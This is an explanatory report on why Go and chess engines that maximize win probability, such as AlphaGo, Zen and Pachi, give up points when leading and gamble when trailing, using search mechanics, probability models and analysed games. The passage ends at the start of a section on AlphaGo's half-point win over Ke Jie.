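# Win-probability maximization in Go and chess engines and its effects on play

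## What does a Go or chess engine try to maximize?

An engine is a program that plays a game such as Go or chess. To maximize its probability of winning, an engine estimates the chance that each available move leads to a win and plays the move with the highest estimate. The estimate does not take into account the size of the win. AlphaGo, the DeepMind Go engine that beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016, worked this way, as did its successors AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis explained the principle to reporters in May 2017, after AlphaGo had beaten Ke Jie, the world's top player, by half a point, the smallest margin possible. VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017) quotes Hassabis as saying that AlphaGo "always tries to maximize its probability of winning" rather than the size of the margin.

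Engines built like this attracted attention for play that looks odd to people. They give points away when they are ahead, and when they are behind they gamble on tricks that a competent opponent will see through. These moves are easier to understand if you know what the rules of Go reward and which number the engine uses in training and search.

### Scoring, komi and handicap stones

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the crossings, or points, of a grid, normally 19 lines by 19 with 361 points. Black goes first. Stones never move, but a lone stone or a connected string comes off the board when the opponent fills the last empty point next to it. The game ends when both players pass in succession, and the higher score wins. Tromp and Taylor, in *The game of Go*, define a player's score as the number of points her stones occupy plus the number of empty points that only her stones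 border.

This method is called area scoring. The other common method, territory scoring, counts the empty points a player has surrounded and subtracts the stones she has lost to capture. The two methods give different totals, but under the American Go Association's *Official AGA Rules of Go* (1991) both give the same margin and the same winner.

White receives a fixed number of extra points at the end, the komi, to make up for Black's advantage in moving first. *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go*, by Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud, gives an example on a 7 by 7 board. Black has 21 points and White has 28, so a komi of 5.5 brings White to 33.5, and White wins by 12.5. The half point rules out ties. Finding the right komi has been a matter of trial and error. According to the mathematics site NRICH, it rose from 4.5 to 5.5 and then to 6.5, which Japan introduced only in 2002, and statistics always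 pointed to an advantage for Black at the lower values. The American rules give White 7.5, and DeepMind used the same komi for AlphaGo.

With komi, Black needs a threshold number of points to win. Suppose komi is 7.5 and every point on a full-sized board ends up belonging to either Black or White. If Black has 184 points and White has 177, komi gives White the game by half a point. If Black has 185, Black wins by 1.5. Points beyond 185 don't change the result. People take pride in a big margin and record it, but a tournament table credits Black the same for a win with 185 points as for one with 230.

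When Go players differ a lot in strength, the weaker player takes Black and starts with extra stones on the board, from two to nine under the American rules, and the komi drops to half a point. A strong engine that gives a handicap therefore plays White from a position that would be lost against an equal opponent.

A chess game ends in a win, a draw or a loss, with no margin of victory. A player who gives checkmate with a single pawn left scores the same as one who does it with a queen and two rooks.

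An engine needs a number to compare positions in the middle of a game, and for decades chess programmers wrote the formula for it by hand. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how Stockfish, a leading open-source chess engine, worked at the time. It added up features of the position (material, mobility, pawn structure, king safety and many others), each with a carefully tuned weight, and searched for the line of play with the best total against the opponent's best replies. Engines report these totals in hundredths of a pawn. The totals look a little like a winning margin, but the rules of chess award nothing for them.

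### Search by finished games

Nobody found a comparable formula for Go. Couëtoux and colleagues thought the main obstacle to using the search methods that had worked in chess was the lack of a fast and reasonable way to evaluate a Go position.

A program can evaluate a Go position by playing it out to the end many times with random moves and counting how often each side wins. Bernd Bruegmann's program Gobble did this early on, but it was much weaker than the rule-based Go programs of its time because it didn't use the results of earlier trials to guide later ones. Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, fixed this by growing a tree of moves and spending most of its trials on the moves that have done best so far.

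In each round of the search, the program starts from the current position and moves down the tree, choosing each move by a rule that balances how well the move has done against how little it has been tried. At the edge of the tree, it adds one new position and plays a random game from there to the end (a rollout). It then adds one trial and the resulting win or loss to the record of every move along the path. After many thousands of rounds, the program usually plays the move with the most trials, which is less sensitive to a few unusual results than the move with the best average.

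At the end of each rollout, the board is full and the program computes the exact score to determine the winner. It then records only the result, as 1 for a win and 0 or −1 for a loss. Some earlier programs averaged the final scores instead.

### Policy network and value network

AlphaGo improved tree search by adding two kinds of neural network (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*). A policy network takes a board position and assigns a probability to every legal move, which helps the search concentrate on plausible moves. DeepMind trained it on about 30 million positions from the games of strong human players on an internet server. On positions it had not seen before, it ranked the human's move first 57% of the time. A value network takes a position and estimates the result of the game as a single number between −1 and +1.

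The two come together in the selection rule. In the form that AlphaGo Zero used, the search picks, in position *s*, the move *a* with the largest value of

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average of all the evaluations that the search has collected so far by going through that move, so this term favours moves that have turned out well. P(s, a) is the policy network's probability for the move. N(s, a) counts how often the search has tried it, N(s) counts the trials of all the moves from that position together, and *c* is a constant that sets the amount of exploration. The second term is large for a move that the policy network rates highly and the search has hardly looked at, and it shrinks as the trials add up. Early in a search, then, the choice mostly follows the policy network. In the long run it follows Q. (At the opponent's turns the signs flip, so the search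 also looks for the opponent's good moves.)

When the search reached a new position at the edge of the tree, AlphaGo averaged the value network's evaluation with the result of one rollout. A rollout counted as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, whether the margin was half a point or fifty. If the value network returned +0.4, for example, the position scored +0.7 after a winning rollout and −0.3 after a losing one. In DeepMind's tests, this equal mixture won at least 95% of its games against versions of AlphaGo that used only the value network or only rollouts.

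### The reward

All of these numbers are based on the game's reward, which is zero at every move before the end, then +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Silver and colleagues write *z* for this outcome from the perspective of the player whose turn it is.

AlphaGo's training used the game's result, *z*, in two places. The first came after the policy network had learned from human games. A copy of the network played against earlier versions of itself, and DeepMind adjusted the copy's weights in proportion to *z*. Roughly speaking, this made each move in a won game slightly more probable and each move in a lost game slightly less probable, regardless of how close the game was.

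The value network learned from positions paired with the outcome *z* of the game each came from, scored +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training reduced the squared error, (z − v)², where *v* is the network's output. Similar positions sometimes lead to wins and sometimes to losses, so the output with the smallest error is the average outcome. If a hundred games from similar positions end in 80 wins and 20 losses, that average is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Adding one to a value and halving the result gives the winning probability, which Go players call the "win rate": +0.6 is 80%, 0 is 50%, and −0.8 is 10%, the level below which AlphaGo resigned.

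Such a reward carries little information, because a game of Go runs to a couple of hundred moves and all its positions share a single *z*. When DeepMind trained the value network on complete human games, the network memorized which games had been won. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. To fix this, DeepMind generated 30 million games of self-play, in which the engine's own network played against itself, and took just one position from each. The errors were then almost equal, at 0.226 on the training data and 0.234 on new data.

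AlphaGo's value network learned only from games with a komi of 7.5, so its estimates apply only to that threshold. When Silver and colleagues tested AlphaGo in handicap games against other programs, they therefore had to keep the komi at 7.5 and give Black the extra stones as well, whereas ordinary handicap rules would have removed the komi. AlphaGo gave its opponents four stones and still won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone, 86% against Zen and 99% against Pachi, all strong programs of the period.

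In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues simplified the design with AlphaGo Zero. They removed the human games and the rollouts, and merged the two networks into one that returns both the move probabilities and the value. The network started from random weights and learned only from self-play. Its first run lasted about three days and used 4.9 million games, with 1,600 rounds of search for each move. Training pulled the value toward *z*, as before, and the move probabilities toward the share of search trials that each move had received. Because the values guide those trials, the outcome of the game also shapes the policy indirectly.

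Points appear once in this whole loop, when the program applies Tromp and Taylor's rules to the final board to find the winner. (KataGo, a later open-source engine, adds a value for the score.)

AlphaZero extended the method to chess and to shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. Because chess has draws, the outcome can be −1, 0 or +1, and Silver and colleagues state that AlphaZero optimizes the expected outcome, whereas AlphaGo Zero optimized the probability of winning. The two objectives are equivalent in Go but can differ in chess, where a value of 0 may mean either a certain draw or an even chance of winning and losing. The search ranks these two cases equally.

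### One position, from network to move

The following numbers are invented, and small enough to check by hand. Black is to move and has three candidates, A, B and C. The policy network gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. To keep things simple, let every trial of A return an evaluation of +0.4 and every trial of B return +0.6 (in a real search the evaluations vary as the tree gets deeper). Q starts at zero for a move without trials, and the constant *c* is 1. The very first trial goes to A, which has the highest probability. After that the selection rule gives these totals:

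| Trial | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C | Search picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.10 | A |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.20 | A |
| 6 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.22 | B |
| 7 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.24 | B |
| 12 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.33 | B |

The first five trials all go to A, because the policy network rates it highest and nothing is known yet about B. The exploration term for B keeps growing during these trials, and the sixth goes to B, which is evaluated at +0.6. B now has the better average and few trials, so its total rises to 0.97 and the search keeps choosing it. After twelve trials, B has seven, A has five and C has none. If the search stops there, the engine plays B, which has an 80% winning probability compared with 70% for A, even though the policy network rated A highest.

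The figures in the table don't depend on the margin of victory. They would be the same if Black won by thirty points whenever A worked and by a point and a half whenever B worked.

Accounts of how these engines play often describe moves by the leading side that needlessly give up points or delay the win. This report calls these slack moves. Suppose White leads a Go game by 10.5 points and only small boundary moves remain. One gains three points, another gains one, and neither carries any risk. If White plays the one-point move, Black takes the bigger one, and White wins by less than it could have.

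A desperate move is a move by the trailing side that works only if the opponent errs and usually makes the loss larger. Say Black is 5.5 points behind near the end and plays a stone that threatens to capture a large white group. White has one correct reply, which is not hard to find and captures four black stones that had been safe until then. Black wins if White overlooks it, but otherwise Black loses four points and White gains four, so Black loses by 13.5.

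## Why does maximizing the chance of winning change how an engine plays?

An engine that ignores the margin can play both White's one-point boundary move and Black's doomed threat, but the reasons may differ. One possible reason is risk preference. Giving up points sometimes raises the winning probability, because the exchange makes the result safer or, for the side that is behind, less certain. Another is indifference, where the engine's estimates are too coarse to separate a good move from a bad one and it plays the bad one more or less by chance. What an engine does in a losing position also depends on the assumed opponent, meaning the replies that its search predicts. Each explanation implies somewhat different moves.

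### Risk preference

Suppose that the final score margin, counted from the engine's side with komi included, follows a normal distribution (the bell curve). The mean *m* is the margin to expect on average. The standard deviation *s*, or spread, measures how far the result tends to stray from that average. The engine wins if the margin is above zero, which gives

P(win) = Φ(m/s)

where Φ(z) stands for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. It is 50% at z = 0, about 84% at z = 1 and about 16% at z = −1.

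Since Φ always rises with z, only the ratio m/s matters. If the engine is ahead, *m* is positive, and a larger spread makes the ratio smaller and lowers P. If the engine is behind, *m* is negative, and a larger spread moves the ratio up toward zero and raises P. Calculus gives the same answer:

∂P/∂s = −(m/s²) · φ(m/s)

The height of the bell curve, φ, is always positive, so the sign of this slope is the opposite of the sign of *m*. Some numbers show how much the effect can be worth:

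| Situation | m | s | m/s | P(win) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead, ordinary move | +10 | 8 | 1.25 | 89.4% |
| Ahead, safer move that costs 4 points | +6 | 4 | 1.5 | 93.3% |
| Behind, ordinary move | −10 | 8 | −1.25 | 10.6% |
| Behind, riskier move that costs 4 points | −14 | 16 | −0.875 | 19.1% |

An engine that maximized points would turn down both trades, but one that maximizes its winning probability accepts them and would accept worse ones. In the leading position, it would give up as many as 5 points to cut the spread to 4, because 5/4 is the same ratio as 10/8. In the losing position, it would give up as many as 10 points to double the spread. For small changes, the most it would give up per unit of spread is m/s points (ignoring the sign). That limit is zero in an even game, so under this model the engine should play ordinary point-gathering moves while the game is close and stranger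 ones as it becomes lopsided.

The same arithmetic applies to any contest that counts only wins. *Scoring Strategies for the Underdog* (Skinner, 2011) applies it to sports. In one example, a basketball team makes half of its two-point shots and 30% of its three-point shots, while its opponent makes 55% of its two-pointers. If the team shoots only threes, its expected score drops by 10%, but the variance (the square of the spread) rises by 90%. By Skinner's formula, the switch improves the team's chance of winning once it trails by more than 0.39 points for each possession left, or about 8 points with 20 possessions to go. The favorite should instead reduce the variance. If a team in the lead can either concede one sure point or allow a 50% chance of two, it should concede the point, because the average is the same and a comeback becomes less likely.

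People also play this way, without using the formula. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020), the paper that introduced KataGo, notes that strong players of many strategy games favor simple options when they are winning and look for complications when they are losing. In the forum thread *Bots really strong when receiving handicap?*, a player compared a Go engine that is ahead to the leading boat in a two-boat race, which tries to stay between its rival and the next mark instead of extending its lead.

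The bell curve fits poorly when a single event decides the game. Skinner found the formula less accurate for the Hail Mary, a very long pass in American football that seldom succeeds, because a team generally needs only one of them to work. Many desperate moves in Go also need to work only once. When Black threatens White's large group in the earlier example, Black's winning probability is the chance that White overlooks the threat. If White overlooks such threats 2% of the time and Black's quiet moves win 1% of the time, the threat is the better move, however many points it loses.

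If risk preference explains the lost points, a leading engine should give up points to make its position safer, for example by connecting a weak group or settling a fight that could still go wrong, and a trailing engine should do so to start fights whose outcome is open. Risk preference doesn't explain White's one-point boundary move. The three-point move was just as safe, so the spread is the same for both and the formula rates the three-point move higher.

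### Indifference

But it favors them only very slightly. With a lead of 10 points late in the game and *s* = 2, the ratio m/s is 5 and the winning probability is 99.99997%. A slack move that loses 3 points lowers the ratio to 3.5 and the winning probability to 99.977%, a drop of about 0.02 percentage points. In an even position with the same spread, losing 3 points would lower the winning probability from 50% to 6.7%.

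Older programs had to detect such differences by counting wins in random games. If a move wins each game with probability *p*, a count over *N* independent games estimates *p* with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N). With 1,600 games and *p* near 50%, the error is 1.25 percentage points, far smaller than a difference of 43 points. For the slack move in the lopsided position, the error is about 0.04 points, nearly twice the difference the program needs to detect. The slack move loses about one game in 4,300, so it wins all 1,600 games in about 69% of samples. The program then has two moves with perfect or near-perfect records and no good reason to pick the right one.

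(Random games are sloppy, so their spread is wide, and it takes a bigger lead than 10 points to reach the flat part of the curve. With *s* = 8 it takes 40. A handicap game can start there.)

Baudiš (2011), the main developer of the Go program Pachi, describes this in *MCTS with Information Sharing* as a low signal-to-noise ratio, where the signal is the difference between the moves and the noise is the error in the estimates. When a position is almost won, he explains, a safe move that extends the lead has only a slightly higher expected result than a move with essentially no effect, because so many of the random games are wins anyway. By this account, a program that is far ahead also plays into dangerous sequences and can lose the game, because it barely distinguishes safe moves from others.

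Althofer (2008), in *On the Laziness of Monte-Carlo Game Tree Search in Non-tight Situations*, isolated the effect in a game so simple that nothing else could be going on. Each player has one stone on a separate lane. In each turn a player moves the stone one or two squares, and whoever reaches the end first wins. Two squares is never worse than one, and in these races a single step at the start is always a bad move. The program tries out each of the two moves in a fixed number of random games and plays the one that wins more often. Black starts and has six squares to cover. Althofer varied the length of White's lane and ran 10,000 games for each setting. Black opened with the bad single step in this share of the games:

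| Random games per move | White has 3 squares | 5 squares | 6 squares | 8 squares | 10 squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 38.6% | 20.9% | 20.8% | 39.9% | 49.0% |
| 16 | 17.8% | 4.0% | 4.7% | 24.0% | 49.1% |
| 64 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 4.4% | 44.5% |

When White has five or six squares to cover, Black can win only by starting with a double step. With 64 random games per move, the program almost always does so. When White has ten squares to cover, both moves win nearly all their random games, so the program chooses between them almost at random. Black still won all 10,000 of these races with 16 or 64 random games per move. In the left-hand column, Black is losing and both moves score near zero, so the choice is again almost random. Using more random games helps in every case, but it helps least when the lead is largest.

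Engines in the style of AlphaGo Zero play no random games, but their value networks also make errors, and a longer search doesn't simply average these away. Spight, in *On the accuracy of winrates*, compared two analyses of one Go game by the engine Leela Elf, one with double the search setting of the other. The estimates differed by 3 percentage points or more at 11 of 137 positions. The differences tended to keep the same sign from one move to the next, so lasting features of the position probably caused them. Errors presumably shrink as an estimate nears 0% or 100%, but so do the differences between moves.

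The flat ends of the curve are a familiar nuisance in machine learning. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays with handicap*, compare them to the "vanishing gradient" problem. When a neural network contains S-shaped functions, training can stall because the correction signal has to pass through their flat ends, where it shrinks to almost nothing. Morandin and colleagues give the winning probability an S-shape of this kind, as a logistic function of the points a player is ahead:

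P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · lead))

In the logistic curve that relates points to the winning probability P, β sets the steepness. The slope is β · P · (1 − P), so an extra point adds about 250 times as much to the winning probability at 50% as it does at 99.9%. The Go engine SAI avoids the flat part of the curve by evaluating moves with imaginary bonus or penalty points.

When all the moves have equal values, an engine's choice doesn't have to look random. Wu points out that AlphaGo Zero's selection rule then divides the trials roughly in proportion to the policy network's probabilities. The engine therefore usually plays the move that network rates highest, which may be a normal one. But the policy network learned from earlier searches that also couldn't distinguish the moves well, so its training doesn't particularly favor the move that gains more points.

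Better engines should run into this earlier in the game. As play gets more accurate, the final margin strays less from the expected one, so *s* shrinks. A 10-point lead gives an engine with a spread of 8 an 89.4% chance of winning, and an engine with a spread of 2 practically 100%. Between perfect players, every position has a win probability of either 0% or 100%, so all the moves that keep the win are equal.

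### The assumed opponent

So far *s* has been a property of the game, but an engine's estimate of *s* depends on how well it assumes the opponent will play. The traditional assumption is that the opponent will find the best reply. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) illustrates this with a choice between two chess moves, one that wins a pawn whatever the opponent does and one that wins a rook against almost every reply but loses the queen to one. A search that assumes the best reply chooses the first move because the second could lose the queen.

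This makes sense as long as the pawn is enough. But if the position is lost and the engine can calculate it to the end, assuming perfect replies, every move has a winning probability of zero. One move may set a trap that nine out of ten strong players would fall into, while another pointlessly fills in the engine's own territory, and the search can't rank one above the other. The normal model doesn't help either, because it favors more spread for the side that is behind, and no move can add spread against a perfect opponent.

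Something like this happened to the chess engine BELLE when it defended with a rook against the queen of the grandmaster Walter Browne. BELLE had a table of perfect play for the ending. According to Haworth (2003), in *Reference Fallible Endgame Play*, it apparently chose at random among the moves that would hold out equally long against perfect play. It got a draw in the first game by surviving for fifty moves. In the second game Browne won exactly on move 50. Haworth modeled a player of about Browne's skill and estimated that the best choices among these equal moves would have gained BELLE another quarter of a move on average, so it might perhaps have drawn again. The choice only becomes possible once the program assumes that its opponent makes mistakes. (BELLE at least had the length of the game to go by. An engine that distinguishes only wins from losses doesn't have even that.)

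Searching for moves that are difficult for a fallible opponent is an old idea. *Non-Minimax Search Strategies for Use Against Fallible Opponents* (Reibman and Ballard, 1983) reported that in some situations this helped at least as much as looking one move further ahead.

AlphaGo Zero is somewhere in between. Because of self-play, its value network estimates how often the engine would beat itself from a given position. The assumed opponent makes mistakes, but only the engine's kind of mistakes and only as often as the engine does. A trap that would catch most professionals is worth nothing if the engine itself never falls for it. KataGo's author describes a similar default in the forum thread *KataGo new run*: it picks the moves that are most likely to be good if the opponent is equally strong. (Training against a weaker opponent can change this assumption.)

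Baudiš contrasts this with how people play. A strong player who gives a large handicap plays patiently and catches up as the weaker player makes mistakes. A strong player who is behind in an even game tries to set up complications that are hard to read. Ideally, a program that maximizes its winning probability would find a sophisticated trap. In practice, Baudiš writes, programs that relied on random games tended to choose the move whose estimate from those games was most wrong, and the opponent could easily refute it.

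For example, suppose Black attacks a large white group. Black can capture it by playing at one particular point, and White can save it by playing there first. Any beginner would save the group at once. In a random game with a hundred empty points left, however, each side is about equally likely to play there first, so Black captures the group in about half of the games. If the capture decides the game, the threat scores close to 50% in a position where quiet moves might score 5%. The more obvious and urgent the correct answer is, the more the random games overrate the threat by missing it.

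Cazenave's *Playing the Right Atari* lists useless ataris (threats to capture on the next move) among the typical faults of simple Monte Carlo programs. It also shows a position in which the program rated a losing move for Black as a win, because a rule against playing on certain types of points kept the two white moves that mattered out of its random games. When Cazenave added rules to the random games for handling strings two moves from capture, the program's win rate against GNU Go, a rule-based opponent, rose from 57% to 78% on a 9 by 9 board (100 games with each version, with 100,000 random games per move).

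Tree search corrects much of the error. Once White's replies are in the tree as separate moves, the trials show that the saving move is much better for White, and the search concentrates on it. But the value of Black's threat is still an average over all the trials, including those with wrong replies. Suppose Black's winning probability is 10% after the saving move and 95% after anything else, and 2% of the trials still go to wrong replies. The threat then averages 0.98 × 10% + 0.02 × 95% = 11.7%. A quiet move that leaves Black with 10% whatever White does is rated lower, although the threat gains nothing against a competent opponent. This can also happen in an engine with a value network, because its search averages evaluations in the same way. The gap closes as the search gets longer, because a smaller share of the trials go to wrong replies.

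Forcing moves can also look good because they delay the point at which the search finds a problem. Baudiš describes a game in which Pachi, playing Black, rated a white group as practically dead because White usually chose the wrong point in the random games. Given time, the tree search would find the right point, which made the line look worse for Black. The search then switched to a different black move, for which it hadn't yet found White's answer, and the cycle repeated. Programmers call this the horizon effect. A forcing move can produce it because the move and its answer push the problem two moves deeper into the tree.

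### How to tell them apart in a game record

You usually need the engine's estimates as well as a record of the moves. You can get the estimates from the engine's log or by running it again on the same positions.

If a slack move removed a real danger, and the engine gave it a clearly higher winning probability than the bigger move, risk preference explains it. If there was no danger left and the estimates for the two moves were practically the same, indifference is more likely. Stefan, a programmer on the computer-go mailing list, suggests a similar rule of thumb in *One last rumination on dynamic komi*, that a program is in "coin toss country" when its win rate is very high or very low and many of its candidate moves have almost identical win rates. Running the engine several times can also help. A choice that changes from run to run is a sign of indifference, but a stable one doesn't rule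 it out, because the policy network may break the tie the same way each time.

Comparing an engine's estimated chance of winning before and after the opponent's reply can help explain a desperate move. If the estimate repeatedly falls from, say, 12% after a threat to 3% after the obvious answer, the engine is misjudging its threats. A sound gamble also lowers the estimate when it fails, but it sometimes succeeds, so the gains and losses should roughly cancel out over many such moves against an opponent of the assumed strength. If the estimate is near zero before the threat and stays there after the answer, the engine had no basis for preferring one move to another.

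The difficulty of finding the correct reply also matters. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) looks for possible traps in chess positions by finding moves that a weaker player rates highly but a deep search rates as very poor. You could make the same comparison for the opponent's replies to a desperate move in Go. If a weak engine and a strong one both pick the right reply immediately, the move was not a trap, and the engine's search must have made it look good.

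Some reported behavior has more than one possible explanation. In *Zen beats pro with 2 stones handicap, another at EGC?*, macelee (2016), an amateur 5-dan, recalls games in which Crazy Stone fell a few points behind, ignored moves it needed to answer, and lost by more than 100 points. Ignoring a threat to your own stones rarely creates a chance to win, so these moves don't look like gambles. If Crazy Stone's estimated chance of winning was near zero for every move, it had little basis for choosing among them. If the estimates were still at 20% or 30%, they were probably wrong because its random games didn't reflect which stones were in danger.

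## What was seen in the games of AlphaGo and other Go programs?

Reports of slack and desperate moves go back to the first years of Monte Carlo tree search. Most come from players and commentators who saw the moves but not the engine's estimates. The estimates are public for a few games, which provide better evidence of the cause.

### Programs before AlphaGo

Althofer came across lazy play in 2008 while trying out McRandom, a program that plays many different games by random trials. On the computer-go mailing list, Gian-Carlo Pascutto, who later started the open-source engine Leela Zero, wrote that he had less and less doubt that the effect was real and that "it hurts playing strength". Althofer's races, in which each player moves a stone one or two squares at a time, support his claim. With 16 random games per move, Black won 9,557 of 10,000 races when White had five squares to cover, but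 only 9,264 when White had six, even though the extra square makes Black's task easier.

The early evidence from real Go programs is informal. In July 2016 the commercial programs Zen and Crazy Stone still relied heavily on random games. The player macelee, who had played about 30 games against such programs, wrote that they gave up points quite easily when leading, and that they stood no chance against a player of macelee's level unless they had a very large lead after the middle game. In one game macelee describes, Zen took a two-stone handicap against the Chinese player Li Yuanqun, led for most of the game and lost with one silly endgame move.

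David Wu, who posts as lightvector and later wrote KataGo, answered macelee with a more detailed account. A leading program, Wu wrote, secures the territory it needs for the win so thoroughly that even a weak player in a hurry could defend it, and lets other territory go. He had only rarely seen a strong program lose a won endgame to an equal opponent this way. Such play fits risk preference, because the program gets safety for its points. For programs that are behind, Wu distinguished three situations:

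| Share of random games won | Real chance of winning | Typical play |
|---|---|---|
| About 40–50% | Somewhat lower | Keeps the position tense and complex, fairly well |
| About 30–45% | 5–20% | Tries for mistakes that the opponent won't make |
| Below 30% | Close to zero | Hopeless tries in a lost position |

In the middle row, the moves are failed gambles. The program's estimate of its chances is much too high because its random games overrate threats with obvious answers. Wu called the ranges approximate, and they are based on years of watching programs rather than on a count of games. He added that policy networks had already reduced the problem, since a network trained on strong players' moves rarely suggests such threats.

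### AlphaGo against Lee Sedol

AlphaGo played Black in game 4 on March 13, 2016, after winning the first three games of the match. It built a large area in the center, and Lee looked for a way to break it up. He found move 78, one point from the center of the board. Google later estimated the chance of a human playing there at 1 in 10,000, so AlphaGo had probably spent few trials on it.

AlphaGo's mistake came on the next move. Hassabis said on Twitter that the value network's output was around 70% at move 79 and "then dived on move 87", as WGBH's *after three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016) reported. Between those moves, AlphaGo's estimate was wrong. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says that expert players considered its moves from 79 to 87 poor, and attributes them to a search that had discarded the important line as irrelevant. That would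 explain why AlphaGo didn't foresee move 78, but it is less convincing for move 79, because the white stone was already on the board and AlphaGo only had to find the right answer to it.

AlphaGo probably had a good answer to move 78. *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016) reported the next day that Redmond, the American 9-dan professional who commented on the match, had gone over the game and become convinced that the move didn't work. *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), a review by AI Sensei, a company that sells game analysis, comes to the same conclusion using KataGo, which would have kept a comfortable lead. So the poor moves before 87 came from misreading the position, not from slack or desperate play. With an estimate of 70%, AlphaGo had no need to gamble and was nowhere near the flat end of the curve.

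The moves that people called desperate came later. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* (2016) describes strange moves towards the end of the game, when AlphaGo was behind, that seemed to be testing Lee. They lost points. Lee had run out of his main thinking time and had to play quickly, but he answered accurately, and AlphaGo resigned. By the account in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, its estimate was then below 20%. (DeepMind's 2016 paper gives 10% as the threshold for resigning, so the team may have used a higher one in this match.)

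AlphaGo's estimates did not account for Lee's clock and assumed an opponent that errs about as often as AlphaGo itself. They therefore could not favor a move because Lee was short of time. A human player who is behind might sensibly test an opponent who is short of time, and this would show a preference for risk. Some players also objected at the time that a few of these moves used up Black's own ko threats. A ko is a position in which the two sides could capture a single stone back and forth forever. The rules forbid retaking at once, so a player first makes a threat elsewhere that the opponent has to answer. Wasting these threats reduces the chance of winning against any opponent, including a copy of AlphaGo.

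Indifference doesn't explain these moves well either. If AlphaGo resigned as soon as its estimate fell below 20%, its estimate was at least 20% when it chose each of them. On the logistic curve, an extra point at 20% still adds about two-thirds as much to the winning probability as it does at 50%, so losing points should have noticeably lowered the estimate. Misjudged threats are therefore the most likely cause. The search may have averaged in too many wrong replies by White, or the forcing moves may have delayed the bad outcome beyond the part of the tree that the search had explored. Confirming this would require AlphaGo's estimates before and after each of Lee's answers, but Hassabis's tweets only go up to move 87.

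For game 5, more of AlphaGo's estimates are public. In September 2016 DeepMind published commentaries on the match by Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten the year before, with analysis by the Chinese professionals Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang. According to the American Go E-Journal's *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries* (2016), they include the engine's own assessments during play. Fan, Gu and Zhou (2016), in *Challenge Match*, give these winning probabilities for AlphaGo, which had White:

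| After move | AlphaGo's estimate |
|---|---|
| 26 | 56% |
| 68 | Above 70% |
| 80 | 76% |
| 90 | 84% |
| 106 | 86% |
| 144 | 92% |

The game looked much closer to spectators. Hassabis (2016) wrote in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* that commentators went back and forth until the very end about who was ahead.

With move 58, AlphaGo made an exchange that killed a group of its own stones. Fan and colleagues call the choice foolish from a human point of view, but they found that the win-probability estimate had barely changed. Redmond thought that an early mistake in the game, apparently this one, lost only about five points, but that is still a lot in a close game. In the bell-curve model, losing five points would lower an estimate of 60% to about 35% with a spread of 8 points, or to about 47% with a spread of 15. The actual estimate didn't fall nearly that far, so AlphaGo either failed to find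 the better line or evaluated the sacrifice as worthwhile. White did gain a lot at the bottom soon afterwards. Neither explanation would make this a case of AlphaGo giving up five points because it didn't need them to win.

Move 100 is a better example of trading points for safety. Black had just started to reduce White's center, and AlphaGo, which put its chance of winning at about 85%, left the territory there undefended and played a solid one-space jump. Fan took the solid move as a sign that AlphaGo's estimate was high. Move 264, in the final stage, may also have been slack. In the forum thread *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame*, Spight points out that it was a boundary move worth 1 point when one worth 1.25 points was available. He calls it a misstep rather than one of the silly moves, and it may not have changed the final score. Lee was about 2.5 points behind when he resigned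 at move 280. If AlphaGo had read out the rest of the game by move 264, both moves won and so had the same win probability.

### Zen against Cho Chikun and Park Junghwan

Deep Zen Go, a version of Zen with neural networks, lost a three-game match to the Japanese champion Cho Chikun in November 2016. The University of Alberta's *AlphaGo*, a set of course notes, traces how the program's estimate of its winning chances changed in the deciding game. Around move 137, Zen, playing White, estimated its chance of winning at 64%. In its random games, White kept a large group on the right side of the center, because those games did not include Cho's best sequences. The estimate then began to fall. White's moves 156 and 158 gained little, and Cho guessed from them that the program was in trouble. After move 164 the estimate was 48%. Three moves later Cho cut the group off, it died, and Zen's operator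 resigned.

Zen's estimates were between 48% and 64%, the range where points matter most, so indifference to points probably doesn't explain the two small moves. The fall in the estimate suggests that the random games were overoptimistic and that the search gradually corrected for this. Someone who saw only the moves might have thought Zen was playing carelessly because it was ahead.

Zen lost to the Korean professional Park Junghwan at the World Go Championship in March 2017. A player in the thread with Spight and Novack cites a professional's view that Zen had been ahead by roughly the value of komi. It lost part of this lead, probably through slack moves. Near the end it lost more because it had counted dead stones at the top as alive in a seki, a standoff in which neither side can capture the other. Confusion over komi and between the Chinese and Japanese rules made things worse. The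 points Zen had given up earlier seemed surplus only because its count was wrong.

### The half-point win over Ke Jie

AlphaGo played White in the first game against Ke Jie on May 23, 2017, and won by half a point after 289 moves. The other two games against Ke and all five against Lee ended in resignation, so this is the only game of the two matches with a counted margin.

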